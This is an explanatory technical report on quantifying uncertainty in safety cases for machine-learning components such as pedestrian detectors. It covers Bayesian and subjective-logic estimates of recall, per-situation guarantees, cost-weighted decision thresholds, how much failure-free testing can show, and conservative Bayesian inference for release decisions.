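# Uncertainty quantification for engineering decisions in safety cases for machine-learning components

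## Safety cases and the uncertainty behind an engineering decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear power, rail and air-traffic control already use safety cases, often because a standard or a regulator requires them. Safety cases are now spreading to road vehicles. The first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

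Many of these systems now contain a machine-learning component, such as a pedestrian detector in a car, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from written rules. The safety argument for such a component rests on a finite number of tests, and somebody has to decide from those tests whether to put the system into service. Uncertainty quantification measures how far the tests could mislead whoever makes that decision.

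### What a safety case contains

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, defines a safety case in terms of safety for "a given application in a given operating environment", so nobody can show that a detector is safe in general.

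A small published example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, following AMLAS. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network uses the camera image to classify it. If the network classifies the object as a pedestrian, the car brakes.

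| Element | In the SMIRK safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The component identifies pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds |
| Context | A rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian |
| Assumption | The earlier hazard analysis found the right requirements for the component |
| Argument | Meeting numeric targets on pedestrians absent from the training data gives grounds to expect detection throughout the stated conditions |
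| Evidence | Test results, inspection records, logs of how the team generated the data |

The numeric targets include a miss rate of at most 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres. Even for this toy road, the documentation consists of 34 artefacts.

The context row describes the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. It has to be accompanied by an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each situation in real use. Two fleets with the same design domain can have very different profiles. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the domain into eight situations by combining three conditions (rain or no rain, low or high wind, day or night). They keep one guarantee for each situation and compute an overall guarantee that weights each situation by how often they believe it occurs.

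### Why a learned component breaks the pattern

According to Lee and colleagues, classical safety cases depend on predictability. Engineers build to a precise specification, list the hazards by systematic analysis, and count on the same input producing the same output. Lee and colleagues write mostly about generative AI, where almost none of this holds. A pedestrian detector is a milder case. It lacks a precise specification, but a network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same image.

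Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Developers of learned components bridge this gap with examples. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe representative data sets as the replacement for detailed specifications. They accept that no data set can list every input, because a single high-definition video frame contains more than six million values. Anything missing from the data is therefore also missing from the specification. The simulator that produced SMIRK's data offered only male road workers and only boys as children, so the data could not include female road workers or girls.

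Testing is also weaker evidence for machine-learning components than for ordinary software. With ordinary software, an engineer can often read the code, find the point where its behaviour changes, and argue that every input between two tests follows the same path. An engineer cannot read a large neural network this way. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that, in regions where the training data are thin, the output depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise one way rather than another.

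An ordinary variation such as reflective clothing can change how well a car detects pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothes that make people more visible to drivers may hide them from automatic brakes. The test covered only three cars, all of model year 2023, according to Automotive Dive. Tests by the motoring organisation AAA found that the effects at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, as reported in *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the AASHTO Journal. The fault may lie in the sensors or in conventional software rather than in machine learning, but the results show that good performance on pedestrians in ordinary clothes is poor evidence of performance on pedestrians in reflective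 ones.

### The safety claim as a contract

Burton and Herd put the problem in a form that makes the missing knowledge visible. Let $I$ be the set of all inputs and $M$ the trained model. Let $A$ stand for the assumptions about the operating conditions, and $G$ for the guarantee that the output has to meet. The ideal contract is

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Whenever an input meets the assumptions, the output meets the guarantee. For SMIRK, $A$ would include clear daylight and a single upright pedestrian, and $G$ would be detection in time to brake. No realistic detector keeps this contract without exception, so Burton and Herd relax it to a probability. Let $\pi(i)$ be the probability of input $i$ under the operational profile, and let $p_{\max}$ be the acceptance criterion, the highest failure rate that the safety case allows. The component is acceptably safe if

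$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} \pi(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} \pi(i)} \;\geq\; 1 - p_{\max}$$

The left side is the share of real operation, within the assumptions, in which the guarantee holds. Nobody can compute it for a car on public roads. A test team can compute something that resembles it: the share of test samples $j$ on which some measurable property $P$ holds,

$$\frac{\#\{j : A(j) \wedge P(j, M(j))\}}{\#\{j : A(j)\}}$$

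The safety argument uses the second quantity to approximate the first. Not knowing the difference between them is the core of what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty.

Part of the difference comes from using a finite test set to represent all inputs. Another part arises because the second formula weights every test sample equally, even though some kinds of input are more common in real use than in the test set. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 9% at night, and the acceptance criterion is a miss rate of at most 2%. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured miss rate is 1.4% and the detector passes. If 20% of real encounters happen at night, the true rate is 2.6% and the detector should have failed. A larger test set with the same proportion of night-time pedestrians would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer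 to 2.6%.

The last part comes from using $P$ in place of $G$. Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a stop-sign detector. They start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs a car meets over that distance gives a permissible failure probability per sign. They then move to single video frames and require correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. For training and testing, they replace this per-frame requirement with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score that combines missed objects, false alarms and position errors.

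Each of those steps can lose the original meaning. A detector that finds signs in 95% of frames might miss each sign briefly, which is probably harmless, or it might miss one sign in twenty entirely. Borg and colleagues guard against something similar by requiring that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss a nearby pedestrian in no more than one image.

Statistics deals well with the sampling part but can do much less about the other two, and a tight confidence interval may distract from them. Burton and Herd describe a robustness measurement with a known confidence interval, where nobody can demonstrate that the samples represent the operating conditions or that the measurement is relevant to the safety claim. They conclude that connecting the measurement to the safety claim takes qualitative argument as well as numbers.

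### Kinds of uncertainty

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, use an imaginary universe of two planets to separate three kinds of uncertainty. An observer repeatedly records the planets' positions and estimates the probability of finding one in a given region of space. Under that model, a planet's position at the next observation is a matter of chance, which is aleatory uncertainty. The estimated probabilities may also be somewhat wrong because they come from a limited number of observations. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks with each new observation. The planets then start to move in a way that contradicts the model, because a third planet exists. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that something like this third planet is missing from the model entirely.

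If a pedestrian detector has a fixed miss rate, the uncertainty about whether it will miss the next pedestrian is aleatory, while the uncertainty about the miss rate itself is epistemic. The effect of reflective clothing is an ontological uncertainty for a team that has not thought of it, and becomes epistemic once the team lists it for testing.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance (aleatory) or ignorance depends partly on the model. Newton's laws, for example, describe the same two planets without any chance. Likewise, misses that look random when pooled into one rate may turn out to depend on darkness or rain once engineers record those conditions. A better model can therefore sometimes remove aleatory uncertainty that more data could not remove under the original model.

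Ontological uncertainty is harder to deal with, since more samples of familiar situations do not reduce it. Gansch and Adee rely mainly on field observation after release. They also want the safety case to address this uncertainty openly, because it can never be ruled out for a vehicle in an open environment.

Deep uncertainty is a different sort of concept because it describes what the people involved in a decision know and can agree on. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. Burton and Herd see safety assurance as an effort to reach decisions under risk and avoid decisions under uncertainty, but that effort sometimes fails. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a state in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree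 on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

All of these disagreements can arise over one braking system. Engineers may dispute whether simulated images predict behaviour on real roads, or how often people cross unlit roads on foot. They may also dispute how to weigh a missed pedestrian against unnecessary braking, which no number of test images will settle. Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can still control by braking. They rated unnecessary braking as somewhat less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

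A detector also outputs a confidence score, say 0.93, for each box it draws around a supposed pedestrian. This score is easy to confuse with the uncertainties above, but it concerns a single prediction. A safety case needs an estimate of how often the component fails across its whole operation, and of how uncertain that rate is. Burton and Herd caution that the scores may not match the actual probability of being correct, and Varshney and Alemzadeh add that they are least informative where training data are absent. A system can still use such signals. SMIRK, for example, has a second network that rejects images unlike its training data. That network needs its own evidence because it too will sometimes fail.

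### What makes a decision defensible

A decision is defensible if a sceptical assessor can check how the team reached it. The team therefore has to state which alternatives it considered, what it assumed, how uncertain the important quantities are, and what rule it used to choose. A defensible decision can still turn out badly. The assessor may also reject it, but can then identify the assumption at fault.

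The invented detector above has miss rates of 1% by day and 9% at night. Suppose the developer believes that 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, while the assessor believes 20%, and the detector can be released only if its overall miss rate is no more than 2%. The overall rate is 1.8% on the developer's figure and 2.6% on the assessor's, so they disagree about release. The rate exceeds 2% once the night share passes 12.5%, so they need to find out whether the true share is above or below that. If the developer had submitted only the measured 1.4%, the assessor could not have seen that the decision depends on the night share.

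A safety case needs to be equally open about where its thresholds come from. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% accuracy target from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked by experiment that it suited their simulator. That is reasonable for a demonstrator, which they say should never be used in a real vehicle. For a product, an assessor would want the target derived from a tolerable level of harm, much as in the stop-sign calculation.

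The most obvious decision that needs this treatment is whether to release a system, and withholding a useful one can also cause harm. The IIHS found that pedestrian emergency braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27%, so keeping it off the road would allow crashes it could have prevented. The decision that a safety case supports may also need to change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a scenario in which a company, RobotCorp, wants to deploy an AI coding agent. The analysis found no way to make the case for deployment as first framed. It ended with a wider definition of the system, extra controls, and a less critical decision about whether to invest in more controls and evidence before deciding on deployment.

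A second decision is whether to restrict use. A restriction narrows $A$ in the contract, so the guarantee has to hold over fewer inputs. Limiting the hypothetical detector to daylight lowers its miss rate to 1%, and the disagreement over night-time encounters no longer affects the result. Gansch and Adee classify such limits as uncertainty prevention and would generally try prevention first. However, pedestrians lose the protection at night, and the developer now has to show that the system recognises when it has left its permitted conditions.

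Engineers must also decide what data to collect, which depends on more than the general qualities they require of a data set. In the dispute over the night share, another 10,000 night images would not help, because both sides already accept the 9%. A count of pedestrians on the intended roads could settle it. If the 9% were based on only a few dozen pedestrians, collecting the images might be more useful than the count.

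## What a single performance score leaves out

A miss rate of 9% can come from 9 misses among 100 pedestrians or from 900 among 10,000. Both results give the same point metric, a single-number performance score with no indication of its uncertainty, but the larger test is far stronger evidence that the true rate is close to 9%. A standard calculation uses the counts to quantify the uncertainty about that rate.

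### From counts to a distribution

Let $p$ be the unknown rate at which a component succeeds, and treat each test as an independent trial. A particular sequence of $r$ successes and $s$ failures then has probability $p^r(1-p)^s$. Bayesian inference combines this with a prior, which describes what the assessor believed about $p$ before the test. Under a uniform prior, every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, and the result is

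$$p \mid r, s \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(r+1,\; s+1), \qquad \mathbb{E}[p] = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The Beta distribution is a curve over values from 0 to 1 that narrows as tests accumulate. An assessor can read from it a credible interval, a range that contains $p$ with a stated probability, given the prior and the data.

*Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs. Its recall, the share of real signs it detects, is 98%. A Beta(471, 11) distribution describes the uncertainty in this figure, with a 95% credible interval from about 96% to 99%. The institute suggests using the lower end as a cautious estimate.

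The distribution also gives the probability that the component misses its acceptance criterion, which a single score cannot. Suppose the safety case allows the network to miss at most 3% of signs. The measured miss rate of 2.1% is within this limit, but under Beta(471, 11) there is a 14% probability that the true rate is above 3%. If the network had recognised 4,700 of 4,800 signs, the measured rate would be the same, but that probability would be below 0.1%. An assessor who is given only "98% recall" cannot tell these two cases apart.

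The method extends to components with more than two outcomes. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the multi-outcome version, the Dirichlet distribution, to a classifier that sorts structures into four damage states. Its decision analysis uses the whole distribution instead of one error rate per state.

### The same counts as an opinion

Safety researchers often write these counts in the notation of subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. A subjective-logic opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

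$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The values $b$, $d$ and $u$ sum to one. The 2 comes from the uniform prior, which counts as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The expected success rate is $b + au$, where the base rate $a$ is the success rate assumed without evidence. With $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$, this equals the mean of the Beta distribution above, so the opinion contains the same information in a form that is easier to combine with other opinions. For the construction signs, $b = 0.975$, $d = 0.021$ and $u = 0.004$.

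The uncertainty $u$ depends only on the number of tests. It shrinks just as fast when the test images are unrepresentative or badly labelled. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, start from a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They then add further uncertainty to allow for what they do not know about the quality of the dataset. (Trust discounting, a formal operation for such adjustments, belongs with the methods for combining uncertainties.)

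### One detector in many situations

CUBICS applies this calculation to each situation separately, so each has its own guarantee. Herd and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images labelled by weather and time of day. They divided the test images by those labels and treated each labelled person as one trial. The intervals in the last column follow from their counts and a uniform prior.

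| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty $u$ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 0.647–0.659 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 0.636–0.664 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.10–0.44 |

The pooled figure is very precise and describes performance in clear daylight well. It describes performance in fog at dawn or dusk badly, but nobody could tell this from the figure alone, because the 22 people in those conditions have almost no effect on a total of 24,650.

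The pooled recall holds only for the mix of situations in the test data, like the overall miss rate in the day-and-night example. A fleet that encountered a fifth of its pedestrians in foggy half-light and the rest in clear daylight would have an expected recall of 0.57.

Herd and colleagues also combine the situations into one overall opinion, weighting each by its share of the data. The expected recall is again 0.653, but the uncertainty is about 21 times the pooled value, and they conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident. However, much of this increase comes from giving each situation its own prior weight of 2. With $k$ reasonably large situations and $N$ people in total, the weighted uncertainty is roughly $2k/N$, while the pooled uncertainty is roughly $2/N$. Dividing the same people into fifteen groups at random would therefore raise the uncertainty about fifteenfold,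 even if the detector performed equally well on every group. The low recall in fog is much better evidence against pooling than this ratio.

In operation, a vehicle may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. CUBICS therefore splits each observation across the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the vehicle assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to fog, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for fog. This makes ambiguous data usable, but it pulls the estimates for different situations toward each other. Suppose rain and fog are equally common, the true miss rates are 10% and 50%, and the vehicle always assigns the correct situation a probability of 0.8. The estimates then converge to 18% and 42%, and collecting more data does not correct them.

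Herd and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with eight situations whose failure rates they had set. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the true rates, and the distributions stayed wider for rare situations. The simulation always gave the vehicle its correct situation, so it did not test the splitting into situations.

The results also depend on the prior. Moving the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the expected recall only from 0.6499 to 0.6503 in clear daylight, but from 0.22 to 0.28 in fog at dawn or dusk. In the most extreme case, the data contained a single truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, so the raw recall is 0%. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, but all of that 0.33 comes from the prior. The 95% interval, from 0.01 to 0.84, is too wide to support any claim about trucks in fog.

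Another test moved some of the clear-daylight results into an adverse situation, as if the vehicle had mistaken one for the other. Herd and colleagues conclude that such mistakes mainly make the method behave more like pooling and do not produce overconfident results, but the counts suggest that they can in rare situations. Moving just 1% of the clear-daylight results into fog at dawn or dusk would raise the expected recall there from 0.25 to 0.51 and cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, making fog look safer and better tested than it is.

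### What 22 people in fog can support

Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model where recall is clearly too low, and testing more where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. They say the model needs more testing in fog at dawn or dusk, and that the result would justify either restricting deployment or collecting more data in those conditions.

An expected recall of 0.25 does not look adequate, however. The distribution, Beta(6, 18), gives only a 0.5% probability that the true recall is above one half. If the safety case required a recall of 0.6 in every permitted situation, these 22 people would be enough to show that the detector falls short in this fog, and more tests would only measure by how much. A wide interval is a reason for more testing when the requirement lies inside it, but here the whole interval, up to 0.44, lies below the requirement.

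This conclusion assumes 22 independent trials. People in the same photograph share the same fog, light and camera, so a detector that misses one of them is more likely to miss the next. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, count the images in BDD100K by weather and time of day. The official validation set contains one foggy image from dawn or dusk, and the training set contains 15. Since Herd and colleagues describe using the validation set, all 22 people may come from one photograph. It is unclear whether they used the official set, because Herd and colleagues report 24,650 persons, whereas *SalienDet* (2023) counts 13,262 pedestrians in that set.

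A common correction for such clustering divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people per image and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within an image. With 22 people in one image and a correlation of 0.2, the data are equivalent to about four independent trials. The upper limit for recall then rises from 0.44 to about 0.69, which is above the 0.65 measured in clear daylight. One photograph is not enough to estimate the correlation, and it provides no information about recall in thinner or thicker fog.

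The 22 people alone may not show that this detector is weak in fog, but there are other reasons to suspect it is. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) found that dense artificial fog cut a detector's average precision almost in half, and the thinnest fog cut it by about a sixth.

Excluding fog at dawn and dusk from the operational design domain is still the right decision, but for a different reason. The developer has to show that the component is good enough in all permitted conditions, and one photograph cannot show that. The developer should reopen the question after testing many separate fog scenes, since more people in the same scene would add little evidence. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a suitable kind of test, which keeps the road scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps the combinations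 in which a detector meets a fixed requirement. Such a map could show how thick the fog must be before the restriction applies.

The same dependence makes the intervals for the other situations too narrow. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that successive outputs of a classifier are at best approximately independent. Becker and colleagues group images that may be related, up to 48 at a time, and compute their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups instead of treating every object as a separate trial.

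### Errors of unequal weight

Recall also counts every missed person equally. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more serious than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. The difference matters in BDD100K because, according to Becker and colleagues, 63% of the people in its daytime city test images are less than 32 pixels tall in the detector's input. A recall of 0.65 could therefore come from a detector that misses mostly distant people, which might be acceptable for emergency braking, or from one that misses about a third of people at every distance, which would not be.

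Mean average precision, the usual headline score for object detectors, summarises performance over a range of confidence thresholds, but a vehicle normally runs at one chosen threshold, which determines how many objects it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, chose thresholds aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. A single threshold for all weather missed 25% in fog. Separate thresholds kept the miss rate below 20% in fog, rain, snow and sand, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On night images from BDD100K, meeting the same limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make automatic braking unusable.

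Taylor and colleagues propose fixing the exchange rate between the two errors in advance. Let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms that the developer would accept to avoid one miss, and let $q$ be the probability that a box contains a real object. Reporting the box costs $1-q$ expected false alarms. Dropping it costs the equivalent of $\lambda q$. The detector should therefore report the box when

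$$q \geq \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the detector should report anything with at least about a 5% probability of being real. This rule works only if that probability is accurate, and a detector's raw confidence score often is not.

The same reasoning applies to any classifier whose output triggers an action. Field and Darling (2022), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach To Optimizing Machine Learning Decisions with Prediction Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a filter for web links. In their invented figures, allowing a malicious link incurs a loss of 20, blocking a harmless one a loss of 5 and blocking a malicious one a loss of 1. The filter should then allow a link only if the probability that it is harmless is at least 79%. A cut-off chosen to maximise accuracy would be 50%, because accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

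Unweighted scores are also common elsewhere in AI safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of outcomes that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The benchmarks typically report no confidence intervals.

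### A higher score with a less safe rule

A better score may not make a system safer. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) gives an example from surgery. Before a surgeon clips and removes a gallbladder, guidelines call for a "critical view of safety", in which the anatomy is clear enough to avoid injuring the bile duct. Software analyzes the video and either confirms that the surgeon has reached this view or prompts the surgeon to check again. The dangerous error is confirming the view when the surgeon has not reached it.

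Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. The study calls an insufficient video "disputed" if one expert judged it sufficient. The standard method sets the software's threshold so that it falsely confirms about 10% of insufficient videos on average. On 300 test videos from 18 countries, the software falsely confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient videos, close to that target. It falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%), but only 17 of the other 199 (9%). The 95% confidence interval of the rate for disputed videos is wide, from 9% to 37%.

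The errors concentrate on disputed videos because the insufficient videos that pass the threshold are those with the highest scores. A recogniser that has learned well what experts look for will give high scores to videos that a minority of experts would accept. As the recogniser improves, it confirms fewer plainly insufficient videos. The developer then resets the threshold to keep the overall error rate at 10%, and more of the allowed errors fall on disputed videos. Xiang and colleagues prove that this happens when recognisers differ only in how much random noise affects their scores.

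The measurements are less conclusive than the proof. Of seven recognisers compared on a second dataset, the one with the lowest mean average precision (0.284) falsely confirmed 3 of 20 disputed videos and 8 of 89 others, while the one with the highest (0.439) falsely confirmed 6 of the 20 and 6 of the 89. However, 18 of the 20 disputes came from one lenient rater. In the main test, the less accurate of two recognisers falsely confirmed more disputed videos, 12 against 8. A higher score can therefore accompany a less safe rule, but it does not always do so.

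Xiang and colleagues' remedy, a separate limit for disputed videos, reduced the false confirmations among them from 8 to 2. But the software then confirmed only 10% of sufficient videos in time, down from 35%.

### Where point metrics remain useful

A team that trains dozens of versions of a detector cannot write a safety argument for each one. It can discard the weak versions with little effort by comparing a single score on a shared test set. A wrong choice may waste effort or lose a good model, but it endangers nobody as long as the chosen model is fully assessed before use.

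Comparing two models is also easier than establishing how good either one is. When both are tested on the same images, the difficult images affect both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. Becker and colleagues compared two monitors that predict how a vehicle detector's error rates change with conditions. One monitor uses the detector's internal features, and the other uses only image brightness. Their average prediction errors were 0.031 (interval 0.029 to 0.034) and 0.037 (0.033 to 0.041), respectively. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.007, so the feature-based monitor is better on this measure.

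Even this ranking depends on the mix of situations. The averages give equal weight to city, highway and residential scenes by day and by night. When Becker and colleagues weighted the situations by number of images, the difference fell to 0.0006, with an interval that included zero. City scenes make up most of the images, and the brightness monitor did better there.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* contains evidence for both sides. It reports that detectors with better scores on clean images also tend to cope better with corrupted ones, which supports ranking by one score. But it also compares three ways of training the same detector, using ordinary images, copies repainted in artificial styles, or both. The average precision for each, out of 100, was:

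| Training images | Clear weather | Densest artificial fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 18.7 |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 26.2 |

A team that looked only at clear-weather scores might choose to train on ordinary images alone rather than on both, because the score is 0.1 points higher. In dense fog, that choice would lower the score by 7.5 points.

Ranking models by one score is reasonable when they share a test set, the difference between their scores is larger than its uncertainty, and the order stays the same across the situations and error types that matter. If the order changes, the team can first set a minimum for each critical situation, reject the models that fall short, and rank the rest by the single score. Xiang and colleagues' theory supports this sequence. In their model, once the developer caps false confirmations among disputed videos, a less noisy recogniser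 confirms at least as many sufficient videos as a noisier one without exceeding the cap.

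## What failure-free testing shows about rare failures

Some failures must be so rare that a test of practical size will probably contain none. For example, a safety case for automatic braking might allow one dangerous failure in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. A team that tests 1,000 encounters will most likely see no failure, whether the true rate is half that limit or double it. A test without failures is still evidence, but its strength depends on the length of the test and on what the assessor had good reason to believe beforehand.

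### How many trials a clean record needs

Suppose that a component fails with probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The team wants a test that a component with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would pass with probability at most $\delta$, so it needs $(1-p)^n \leq \delta$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative, gives

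$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.0001$ and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the team needs 29,956 trials. At this confidence level the required number is always close to $3/p$, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many trials.

Here, "95% confidence" means only that a component exactly at the limit would have had a 5% chance of passing. The probability that this particular component is good enough also depends on how likely that was before testing.

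The test rejects many good components too. A component with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. A team can plan from the start to allow one failure, but it then needs about 47,400 trials.

Every trial must come from the situation that the claim covers. If a safety case sets a separate limit of 0.0001 for a kind of fog that makes up 0.2% of encounters, a fleet in normal use needs about 15 million encounters to collect enough foggy ones. Simulation can reduce this number, for instance by using importance sampling to test hard cases more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. A larger $n$ does not solve the separate problem of situations that never arose during the test.

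### The mileage argument

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula to whole cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating that death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet, because it requires observing about 96 deaths.

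The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. A message on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would normally consist of cars already in public use, so its record would come too late to inform the decision to release them.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), had already made this argument at NASA for systems such as flight controls. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours. A test of one copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would run for 114 years.

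Testing can show that a system meets less extreme targets. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a developer could show that its cars do no worse by driving them about 3.9 million miles without an injury. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, found that release decisions combine requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. Bayesian inference can include some of that judgement in the calculation, but it normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few assessors could defend a complete prior for failure rates near one in 100,000.

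Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less prior information. It gives the least favourable result among all priors consistent with the beliefs the assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for autonomous vehicles. The unknown failure rate is $X$, and the safety case allows a rate of at most $p$. The developers aimed for a stricter target, $\varepsilon$. The assessor states only one belief, that $X$ is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$.

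For any prior $F$ that agrees with this belief, the probability that the component meets the requirement after $n$ trials without failure is

$$\Pr(X \leq p \mid n) = \frac{\int_0^p (1-x)^n\, dF(x)}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\, dF(x)}$$

The next step is to find the prior that makes this fraction smallest. The assessor has placed a probability of $\theta$ somewhere between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Within that range, a clean record is least likely at $\varepsilon$ itself, so the claim gets the least support if all of $\theta$ sits there. The remaining $1-\theta$ lies above $\varepsilon$. Any part of it between $\varepsilon$ and $p$ would count in favour of the claim, so the least favourable prior puts all of it above $p$. It goes only just above $p$, because a component there is the most likely of the unacceptable ones to produce a clean record. Bayes' rule then gives

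$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $p = 0.0001$.

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | After 10,000 clean trials | After 30,000 clean trials | Trials needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.957 | 0.993 | 8,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.937 | 32,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.623 | 57,100 |

A well-supported prior belief therefore cuts the test to less than a third of the classical 29,956 trials, while a weak one nearly doubles that number. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. With a target 100 times safer than human drivers, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million for $\theta = 0.9$ and rises to 476 million for $\theta = 0.1$. The advantage disappears once deaths occur. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 79 billion miles with $\theta = 0.9$,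 while the classical method needs 5 billion.

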